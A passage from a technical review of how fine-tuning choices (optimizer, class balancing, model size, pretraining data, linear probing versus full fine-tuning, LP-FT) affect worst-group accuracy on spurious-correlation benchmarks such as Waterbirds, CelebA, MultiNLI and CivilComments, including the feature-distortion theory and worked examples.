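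In fine-tuning experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, replacing SGD with Adam raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 54.4% to 67.2% on MultiNLI and from 43.7% to 69.6% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gains were 1.5 and 0.6 points, smaller than the variation between runs. The gains on the text datasets may be exaggerated, because Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam on those datasets but only one for SGD. On CivilComments, the average over the groups also rose by almost 11 points, so SGD may simply have trained BERT badly.

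The best optimizer probably depends on the dataset. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits after adding to each image one pixel whose position gave away the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update equally large in every direction it covers. The network relied less on the pixel with SGD when the pixel was faint, and less with Muon when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first, whether that is the digit or the pixel, while Muon learns both at once. The network was not pretrained, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

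### Balancing the classes

Class imbalance makes things worse for a rare group that belongs to the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA or waterbirds on land. LaBonte and colleagues compare three standard remedies:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger classes at random, once, before training starts. Every class ends up as small as the smallest.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws each class equally often.
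- Upweighting draws examples as usual but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.7 for CelebA. On average over many batches this is equivalent to upsampling.

They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, on the image datasets and BERT on CivilComments. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both led to what they call a catastrophic collapse, in which WGA dropped steeply during training until it was no better than without balancing.

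The arithmetic of upsampling suggests why. With $K$ classes and $n$ training examples, $n_y$ of them in class $y$, drawing $n$ examples in this way will include each member of class $y$ an average of

$$\frac{n}{K\,n_y}$$

times. On CelebA that is 3.4 times for a blond face and 0.6 times for any other. Over 20 passes, the network sees each of the 1,387 blond men about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. On CivilComments, the figures are 88 for a toxic comment and 11 for a non-toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class, memorizing those particular men instead of learning to recognize blond hair on men in general. This is the mechanism that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2020 for reweighted groups. LaBonte and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, but it fits two of their observations: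 the collapse occurred on the two datasets with the greatest class imbalance, and well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent it.

Subsetting avoids this repetition, and it had the highest WGA of the methods on CelebA, at 74.1%. On Waterbirds it lowered WGA, because the larger class contains its own small group, landbirds on water.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a mixture method, which discards examples from the larger class until the imbalance reaches a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class to balance the two. At a ratio of 2 to 1, this leaves 2,226 landbirds in Waterbirds, about 111 of them on water, and training draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird. This gave a WGA of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 gave the best WGA, 77.6%. Choosing the method and ratio by worst-class accuracy,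 which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as using WGA on all three datasets.

The collapse can be avoided. Idrissi and colleagues tested upsampling and subsetting with the same extensive search they used for plain ERM, including the choice of stopping point. Their WGA figures follow.

| Benchmark | No balancing | Upsampling | Subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
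| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 64.9% |

With tuning, upsampling did at least as well as no balancing on every benchmark. Subsetting lost ten points on CivilComments, which LaBonte and colleagues' account does not predict, since the non-toxic class there has no small group to lose. The MultiNLI classes are already almost equal in size, so subsetting removes only 309 of about 206,000 examples, yet WGA was 2.7 points lower. Differences of that size between methods on the other benchmarks may also be noise.

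### Larger networks under plain ERM

Pham and colleagues varied model size under ERM without balancing the classes. For images, they fine-tuned ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) of several depths, and ResNet-18s and MobileNets of several widths. For text, they used BERT models of several depths and widths. They trained until the networks fitted all or nearly all of the training data and averaged the errors over the last ten passes to reduce noise. They also trained ResNets and BERT models of different sizes from random weights.

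On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the worst-group error fell steadily as the pretrained network grew. On CelebA, size made no clear difference, either in the usual task or in a second one with lipstick as the label and earrings as the cue. Size also made no clear difference on any dataset when models were trained from scratch, so the benefit of size depended on pretraining.

They also reran the two 2020 experiments on model size with plain ERM in place of the reweighted loss, and larger models no longer did worse. Worst-group error fell slightly with size on CelebA, and on Waterbirds it fell and then leveled off at around 50%.

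Pham and colleagues write that going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%", the most quoted number from this work. They don't say whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points, and they plot the errors for each size without listing them, so the number should not be quoted as a gain of 18 points in WGA. Their appendix gives a WGA of 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, for a network it does not name. Starting from that error of 60.5%, a drop of 18.39 points would leave 42.1%, while a relative reduction of 18.39% would leave 49.4%.

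The 39.5% is also far below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning a single ResNet-50, which is a reason to doubt the trend itself. Pham and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all the sizes in each series. This keeps the comparison simple but could favor whichever size the settings suited best. The gain from size might have been smaller, or at least different, if they had tuned every network for its rare groups.

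### Larger networks with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues revisited the question with newer networks and class balancing. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, ranging from 3.4 million to roughly 100 million parameters, with three random seeds each. They trained without early stopping so that any overfitting in the larger models would show.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) generally rose with model size when the balancing method suited the dataset. It rose by up to 12 points among models that fitted the whole training set and by up to 40 points among those that did not. On unbalanced data, or with the wrong balancing method, WGA stayed level or fell as models grew, and it fell most on CivilComments.

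The 40-point figure is a maximum over a range that includes very small models. The smallest BERT has 4.4 million parameters, about 4% of the size of BERT Base. Such a model may do poorly on MultiNLI's rare groups because its language ability is weak, in which case a larger model would do better on every group. The 12-point figure is better evidence of improved generalization to rare groups, because the models compared all fitted their training data perfectly.

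The 2020 theory predicted trouble once networks fit all their training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA kept improving well beyond the size at which networks could do this, but on CivilComments it declined slightly after that point. None of the BERT models fit all of MultiNLI, where WGA rose strongly with size.

Class balancing explains part of the difference from Pham and colleagues' results. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and both studies found gains there. CelebA's classes are highly imbalanced. Pham and colleagues found no gain on it, whereas ConvNeXt-V2 improved with size once LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes. But balancing cannot explain all of the difference. When LaBonte and colleagues added it to Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments, the trend on Waterbirds became much more favorable, whether they trained only the head or every weight. On CelebA, balancing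 raised WGA but did not make it grow with size. The benefit of a larger model on CelebA therefore seems to depend on the network family too.

### More pretraining data

All the image networks in those two studies were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images. Ghosal and colleagues varied both model size and pretraining data. They fine-tuned ViTs and Big Transfer models (BiTs), which are slightly modified ResNets, pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images and many more classes. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds after fine-tuning with plain ERM.

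| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT, ResNet-50 three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Larger networks did better in both families after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the largest network in each family did worse than the middle one. Ghosal and colleagues thus found that size clearly helped on Waterbirds with plain ERM, provided that the networks had seen enough data in pretraining. This finding qualifies LaBonte and colleagues' conclusion that size helps only with suitable class balancing. It also resembles the results for frozen ViTs, which gained more from size after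 pretraining on SWAG than on ImageNet.

Changing the pretraining data had a larger effect than changing the model size, adding 12 to 20 points for the BiTs and 30 to 45 for the transformers. The BiT figures are more trustworthy because the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k (DeiTs) also had different data augmentation in pretraining. Some of the benefit may come from the additional classes rather than the additional images.

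The BiTs also give cleaner evidence on size than the transformers do. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned every BiT for 500 steps, and all three pretrained on ImageNet-21k fitted the training set perfectly. The widest scored 5.4 points higher than the smallest, well beyond the variation between runs. They fine-tuned ViT-B for 2,000 steps but the two smaller transformers for 1,000. ViT-Ti reached only 81.6% accuracy on its worst training group, so its low test score partly reflects underfitting. ViT-S fitted the whole training set and scored 3.8 points below ViT-B.

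To check whether the networks were using the background less, Ghosal and colleagues placed each bird on both a land and a water background. Among birds that a network classified correctly on one background, they measured how often it gave the same answer on the other. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, this rate rose from 77.6% for ViT-Ti to 93.9% for ViT-B. With ImageNet-1k, it was about 72% for both the smallest and the largest transformer. The absolute rates would probably be lower for new birds. The test used 11,788 pairs, the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, so it presumably included birds from the training set.

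The effects were much weaker on CelebA. Ghosal and colleagues used a variant in which the label is gray hair and the cue is gender. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, WGA rose from 91.5% for ViT-S to 94.0% for ViT-B, and from 87.7% for the smallest BiT to 89.8% for the largest. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, it fell from 90.9% for the smallest BiT to 88.3% for the largest. More pretraining data lowered the smallest BiT's WGA by about three points. The large benefits on Waterbirds may therefore be partly due to how well general photograph collections cover birds.

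### Learning from a few counterexamples

Larger pretrained models might do better because they learned to ignore misleading cues during pretraining, or because they learn more from the few training examples that contradict those cues. Tu and colleagues removed those examples to distinguish between these explanations.

They fine-tuned language models on MultiNLI but studied word overlap as the cue instead of negation words. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. But "the doctor mentioned the manager who ran" does not imply "the manager mentioned the doctor", even though it contains all of those words. The HANS test set is built around this cue, and a model that relies on word overlap scores about 50% on it. HANS accuracy measures the same kind of failure as WGA, though it is a different metric.

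BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, scored 49.9% on HANS when trained from scratch and 62.5% when pretrained. Pretrained BERT Large, with 340 million parameters, scored 71.4%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 74.1% at the base size and 77.1% at the large size. Larger models and more pretraining text both improved scores, but each helped less when the other was already large. On ordinary MultiNLI examples, the four pretrained models were much closer together, between 84.5% and 89.1%.

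MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples include 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed examples in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had almost no effect. Pretraining had enabled the models to generalize from a small number of exceptions, but it had not made them immune to the word-overlap cue. RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the others as the exceptions became rarer.

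Ghosal and colleagues found the same dependence in images. They removed increasing shares of the 56 waterbirds on land before fine-tuning. WGA fell for both a small ViT and a BiT of similar size, and the BiT was close to chance with 90% of these images gone. The linear probes on CLIP and SigLIP 2 had also lost most of their WGA when no training image contradicted the background, so these models need counterexamples whether or not the backbone is updated.

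How many counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the exception is to learn. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to detect paraphrases and the cue is that both questions contain the same words. The training set has 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On PAWS, a test set of such pairs, the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and neither model size nor more pretraining text made a consistent difference.

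Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, whose sentences follow a handful of templates, but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. A larger pretrained model can therefore make better use of a few exceptions when the pattern behind them is simple, but it may gain nothing when the pattern is subtle and the exceptions are few. Practitioners can at least check how many training examples contradict a known cue before paying for a larger model.

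### Models with billions of parameters

The largest networks in these experiments have a few hundred million parameters, which is small by current standards. The evidence for larger models is more limited. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted cues. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document tended to include a date that had nothing to do with the question. The cue was present in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. After training 162 models, Shuieh and colleagues thought that larger ones might be more robust overall but called the evidence inconclusive. On one instruction-following task, the smaller models sometimes did slightly better. The study measured task accuracy rather than WGA and did not compare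 training every weight with training only some.

More counterexamples can also make models of this size less accurate on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take both images and text, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, and varied the share of training examples in which a spurious cue was misleading. As that share grew, both models became more accurate on misleading examples, including kinds of cue that were absent from training. But they became less accurate on ordinary examples, possibly because they had learned a new shortcut from the altered training data.

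## Why full fine-tuning can distort features, and what that implies for shortcuts

Larger pretrained models often reached higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) under full fine-tuning (FT), but FT can also damage useful pretrained features. The main theory of this damage, called feature distortion, comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues. In this theory, training changes the features along directions present in the training data and leaves other directions as they were. The theory contains no misleading cue, so we would need a further assumption to conclude from it that FT relies on shortcuts more than linear probing (LP) does.

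### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Kumar and colleagues simplify the network to two linear layers. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head is a vector $v$ of $k$ weights, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. The correct answers come from a model of the same form, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and the pretrained backbone $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$. The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$ and span only part of the input space. Test inputs also vary in directions outside that span. As a rough example, Kumar and colleagues give 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions.

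Both methods minimize the squared error $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$ by gradient descent with very small steps, where $Y$ holds the training targets. LP updates only $v$. FT also updates $B$, using the gradient

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The rightmost factor in the gradient is $X$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so gradient updates don't change $Bu$. An input in that direction keeps its pretrained features however long training lasts, while the features of the training inputs change.

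The head and the backbone also move together. Throughout FT, the quantity

$$vv^\top - BB^\top$$

stays constant, so a large change in the head requires a large change in the backbone. A new head usually starts at zero or at random values, far from the ideal $v_\star$, and has a long way to go.

A single head has to work with both changed and unchanged features. In directions missing from training, the features are still the pretrained ones, so the head would have to come close to $v_\star$ to do well there. Getting that close would change the features of the training inputs so much that the predictions on them would be wrong. FT therefore makes errors either on the training inputs or in the missing directions, and because it minimizes the training error, it makes them in the missing directions.

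### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers and the backbone produces a single feature. The true weights are $(1, 1)$, so the correct answer is the sum of the two numbers. The pretrained backbone has weights $(0.707, 0.707)$, which are proportional to the true weights, and the head starts at 0. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 1.

LP leaves the backbone unchanged and fits a head $h$ with $0.707h = 1$, so $h = 1.414$. On the input $(0, 1)$, which training never covered, it correctly predicts $1.414 \times 0.707 = 1$.

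Under FT the second backbone weight stays at 0.707, because the training input has a zero in that position. Let $b$ be the first backbone weight. The coupling keeps $h^2 - b^2$ at its starting value of $-0.5$, and training ends when $hb = 1$. Substituting $h = 1/b$ gives

$$b^4 - 0.5\,b^2 - 1 = 0,$$

so $b = 1.132$ and $h = 0.884$. The model now fits the training input perfectly but predicts $0.884 \times 0.707 = 0.625$ on $(0, 1)$. Part of the increase that the head needed went into the first backbone weight instead, and the second weight got no such increase.

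LP-FT starts from the probed head of 1.414, where the training loss is already zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so the weights don't change and the prediction on $(0, 1)$ stays at 1. Starting the head part of the way to 1.414 partly helps. From $h = 1$, FT ends with a prediction of 0.80.

The example is favorable to LP-FT because the pretrained feature is perfect. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT avoids distortion, but their proof covers only this case, in which LP alone would do as well. They have no upper bound on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) uses an approximation based on the network's gradients to extend the analysis to transformers. It attributes the smaller feature change under LP-FT to the nearly optimal predictions after probing and the larger weights of the trained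 head.

### The lower bound

The main theorem puts a floor under the error of FT on shifted data, at every moment $t$ of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(t)} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the average squared error on the shifted test data, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the vector of true weights on the inputs. The other quantities are as follows.

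- $\Sigma$ describes how the test inputs vary, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their variation (the mean square) in the direction where they vary least. If the test data never left some directions, this would be zero and the bound would be empty.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ measures the overlap between $R_0$, the input directions that the pretrained backbone uses, and $S^\perp$, the directions missing from training. It takes the worst case over $R_0$, so it is zero if even one direction in $R_0$ lies entirely within the training data.
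- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ is the alignment error of the starting head $v_0$. A perfect head makes it zero, and the floor disappears.
- $\epsilon$ is the error of the pretrained features. It enters with a minus sign because the flaws in the features and the changes from FT could happen to cancel out.

The proof drops constant factors along the way, so the expression gives the form of the floor more reliably than its height. In the worked example, with test inputs that vary equally in both directions, it comes to 0.24, while the actual value of $\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}}$ is 0.375. (The example has one dimension too few to meet all the conditions of the theorem, but the comparison shows how the terms combine.)

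A second theorem shows that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of LP's error to FT's error on shifted data goes to zero. On data like the training data, FT has the lower error. If the features are imperfect, no linear head can fit the training data exactly, but FT can adjust the features until one does.

If $\epsilon$ is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no information. The theorem is therefore about good pretrained features and large shifts, and it doesn't imply that FT is worse in general.

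### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on real networks, mostly ResNet-50s with different kinds of pretraining, plus a CLIP ViT-B/16 for the ImageNet tests. They chose the settings for each method using validation data that resembled the training data.

| Training data | Shifted test data | FT | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | STL, a different collection | 82.4% | 85.1% |
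| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 (broad categories) | new subtypes of the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17 (animals) | new subtypes, such as other bears | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| FMoW satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5% | 69.7% |
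| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, unusually hard photographs | 27.8% | 45.7% |

On the ten tests with distribution shift, average accuracy was 59.3% for FT, 66.2% for LP and 68.9% for LP-FT. On new data like the training data, the averages over six datasets were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%. FT therefore scored about two points higher than LP in distribution but about seven points lower under shift. LP beat FT on eight of the ten shifted tests. The two exceptions were the close replicas, where the theory predicts no advantage for LP.

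Excluding DomainNet reduces LP's average lead over FT under shift from 6.9 points to 5.0. On DomainNet, FT also did worse than LP on new sketches, which involved no shift, at 84.5% against 89.4%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

They also measured how far the features moved, using the Euclidean distance between an image's features before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance under FT was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Under LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. The same pattern held on the other datasets, except on FMoW, where FT moved the features of the shifted images further. On DomainNet, FT moved the features of new sketches by about 2.08, compared with 0.002 under LP-FT, which supports the view that the FT run badly damaged the network.

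The reduction under LP-FT is strong evidence that a poor starting head causes much of the movement. The difference between familiar and shifted images is weaker evidence for the theory. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data don't move at all, but in the real network the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Photographs of brown bears and black bears share most of their visual content, so the training data presumably cover most of what the test images contain.

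If FT is merely overfitting, early stopping should help. Kumar and colleagues tested this under favorable conditions, choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data itself. FT rose to 61.3% on average, still well below the 67.1% of LP with its penalty chosen in the same way. The exception was again FMoW, where FT now led LP by 40.2% to 37.1%. The overall result fits the theorem, which applies throughout training.

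### Better features and the benefit of scale

The theory predicts that if more parameters or more pretraining data give better features, LP's error under shift should shrink towards zero, while FT's should stay above a nonzero minimum however good the features are. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect LP's advantage to grow as pretraining improves. They tested four backbones on the shifted Living-17 images. MoCo pretrains on unlabeled images, and version 1 gives weaker features than version 2.

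| Backbone | LP | FT | LP minus FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 66% | 71% | –5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 67.3% | 11.3 |
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 4.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.6% | 81.5% | 6.1 |

FT did better than LP on the backbone with the weakest features, as the theory predicts. Among the other three backbones, LP's advantage doesn't grow with feature quality, if LP accuracy is a fair measure of that quality. Moving from the CLIP ResNet-50 to the CLIP transformer raised accuracy by 14.2 points with FT and 9.0 with LP. Four backbones that differ in architecture, size and pretraining can't settle whether better pretraining benefits LP much more than FT, but they give little support to that idea. The theorem rules out zero error for FT, but FT's error could still fall substantially before reaching its lower bound.

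### Measurements on CLIP that don't fit

In the theory, accuracy falls under shift because the head starts out bad and because features move for the training data but not for the shifted data. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, found a drop in accuracy when neither cause was present. They fine-tuned CLIP transformers on DomainNet photographs and tested them on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. They built the head from CLIP's text features for the class names, so it worked well before any fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on photographs from 82.5% to 88.5% but lowered average accuracy on the four shifts from 58.3% to 54.7%.

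The features of the shifted images also moved further than those of the photographs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Nam and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the theory's assumptions, since real networks aren't linear and paintings aren't perpendicular to photographs. They argue that FT weakens the connection between CLIP's image and text features.

*Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) tested whether the fault lies only in the head. It took snapshots of CLIP during fine-tuning on ImageNet and fitted a new linear head to each on the shifted data. The new heads were less accurate on later snapshots. In the linear theory, features outside the training directions don't change, so a new head fitted to data entirely outside those directions would do as well as before. FT therefore appears to damage features in real networks more broadly than the theorem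 describes, and a good starting head can limit the damage but may not prevent it.

### From missing directions to rare groups

None of the ten tests has groups defined by a label and a spurious cue, and all the results are average accuracies. Applying the theory to shortcuts requires deciding whether a group counts as a direction missing from training, which depends on whether the group is rare or completely absent.

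The linear model can represent both cases. Let the first input be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the second $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. Only the bird matters, so the true weights are $(1, 0)$. Suppose the pretrained backbone is perfect and has the same weights, so it ignores the background.

If every training image has the matching background, the only inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The direction $(1, -1)$, a waterbird on land, is missing, so the theorem's mechanism applies. LP learns a head of 1 and leaves the background with a weight of 0. FT from a head of 0 moves both backbone weights by the same amount, because the two inputs are always equal. It ends with a head of 0.707 and backbone weights of $(1.207, 0.207)$. Multiplying the head by the backbone weights gives the bird a weight of 0.854 and raises the background's weight from 0 in the pretrained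 backbone to 0.146 in the fine-tuned model.

The score for a waterbird on land falls from 1 to 0.707, but it is still positive, so the model still classifies the bird correctly. With a worse starting head of $-1$, FT ends with a head of $-1$ and backbone weights of $(0, -1)$. The model then uses only the background and misclassifies every bird on the wrong background. This is an extreme case, since new heads normally start much closer to zero, but it shows that distortion can produce a complete shortcut.

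If the training data include a few counterexamples, as in Waterbirds, where about 5% of the birds appear on the other background, the direction $(1, -1)$ is no longer missing and the theorem no longer guarantees an error. The only weights that fit all the training data are $(1, 0)$. During FT, the background weight first rises, because the background agrees with the label in most images, and then falls back to zero as the model fits the counterexamples. The fall is slower when counterexamples are rarer. In this small model, training to the end therefore removes the shortcut that would remain if training stopped too early.

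Real networks don't recover as fully. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted every Waterbirds training image still had a WGA of 60.0%. Real images have far more than two dimensions, so a network can fit a rare image without learning to ignore the background. A 224-by-224 color image contains 150,528 numbers, and the 4,795 training images can span at most 4,795 dimensions of that space. A network could fit the 56 waterbirds on land using details found only in those photographs.

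This gives a second way to connect the theorem to rare groups. In slides on the paper, Kumar and colleagues point out that the bound applies whenever test data have directions outside the training span, which can happen even without a shift if there are very few training examples. The 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land surely miss much of that group's variation. But the other groups have missing directions too, including the 3,498 landbirds on land, and the theorem bounds the average error over all the test data. It doesn't show that the error falls mainly on the rare group, or that the model errs by using the background.

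FT therefore brings shortcuts back only if it strengthens the cue more than the core features, and the counterexamples are too few, or take effect too late, to reverse this. A probe on the frozen features must also have relied less on the cue to begin with. This isn't always true, since such probes already use the background on Waterbirds. Unlike real features, the frozen features in the linear example were perfect because they left out the background.

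### Theories that include a cue

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, add a spurious cue to the same kind of two-layer linear model. In their training data the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance $\eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2$, and the cue equals the label plus noise with variance $\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2$. At test time the cue is pure noise. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature a share

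$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2+\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight and the cue the rest. If the cue has three times the noise variance of the core feature, the core feature gets 75%. If the noise levels are the other way round, it gets 25%. Training thus favors whichever feature predicts the label more reliably.

They then evaluate the learned features by fitting a new head on data without the spurious correlation. If the core feature is less noisy than the spurious cue, the error approaches at most $1 + \eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2/\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2$ times the best possible error, which is never more than double. If the core feature is noisier, the error can be many times the best possible, and a new head cannot fix it.

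This supplies the missing premise only when the background predicts the label better than the bird does. In the standard Waterbirds benchmark, the labels are correct and the background is misleading in 5% of images, so by this account training should favor the bird. Ye and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 by fitting a new head to its features before and after FT. With correct labels, FT raised WGA by 1.8 points. When they flipped 10% of the labels, which makes the bird less predictive than the background, FT lowered WGA by 5.5 points. FT can therefore improve or damage the features for the rare groups, depending on how noisy the labels are.

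The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out any harm from having few examples of a rare group. It models training from random weights, so only the experiment involves pretraining.

In other analyses, the network relies on the cue because it is simpler than the real rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a nonlinear two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. The cue is a single separate input that usually matches the label. The cue's weight grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies the majority examples with confidence, they produce little gradient, and learning slows before the network has picked up the real rule. By the end of the training period the theorem covers, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority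 and 0% on the minority, even though the network has seen enough data to have learned the rule if the cue had been absent.

That theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but doesn't forget the cue. Earlier papers also differ on how long the cue suppresses learning of the core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, within a set number of steps, a small convolutional network learns the cue but barely learns the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks keep learning the core feature, but more slowly when the cue is simpler.

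These results make it plausible that FT strengthens a simple cue first. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) likewise argues that explanations based on feature distortion also need to account for this preference for simple features. But the proofs behind those results concern networks that start from small random weights and have to learn both features from scratch. A pretrained backbone may already represent birds well, which could give the core feature a head start.

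Theories that do start from pretrained weights show that these weights can affect which features FT uses. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes a task in which only a few of many inputs are relevant and pretraining has already identified some of them. Under suitable conditions, FT keeps those and finds the remaining ones before it picks up any new irrelevant input. However, it may keep irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows in a similar model that the balance between reusing old features and learning new ones depends on the relative size of the initial weights in different layers.

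Both models assume independent inputs, so an irrelevant input cannot predict a relevant one the way a water background predicts a waterbird. The analyses include either a shortcut cue or pretraining, but not both. The claim that FT restores shortcuts in a pretrained model therefore rests on experiments, and the results of Ye and colleagues show that the claim can fail even on Waterbirds.

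## Probing first, then fine-tuning, and other ways to limit change

If large changes to the features cause much of the harm in full fine-tuning (FT), methods that limit those changes should keep worst-group accuracy (WGA) higher. LP-FT limits them by fitting a linear probe first, then fine-tuning every weight with the fitted probe as the starting point. Other methods freeze some layers or average the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

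### The LP-FT recipe and how it goes wrong

1. Compute the features with the frozen backbone and fit the head until its training loss stops falling. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* uses logistic regression with a penalty chosen on validation data.
2. Put the fitted head on the network, and freeze the batch-norm layers if it has any.
3. Train all the other weights at a small learning rate, choosing the rate and the stopping point on validation data.

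If probing stops too early, the head is still far from its best value when the backbone starts to change, which is the problem LP-FT is meant to avoid. A likely symptom is a training loss that falls steeply in the first steps of fine-tuning. Probe length varies a lot across published versions. Trivedi and Koutra probe for 100 or 200 passes through the data, while Zaazou and Thomas probe for only 5 before fine-tuning, although they train their stand-alone probe for 30.

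LP-FT needs a lower learning rate than ordinary FT because the head already works. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, divide every rate they try by ten. On DomainNet, Trivedi and Koutra used $3\times10^{-7}$ for LP-FT and $3\times10^{-4}$ for FT. They found that acceptable results required small rates and frozen batch-norm layers. If the rate is too high, validation accuracy may fall below the probe's own accuracy early in fine-tuning, and the features will change a lot. A rate that is too low leaves the model essentially the same as the probe.

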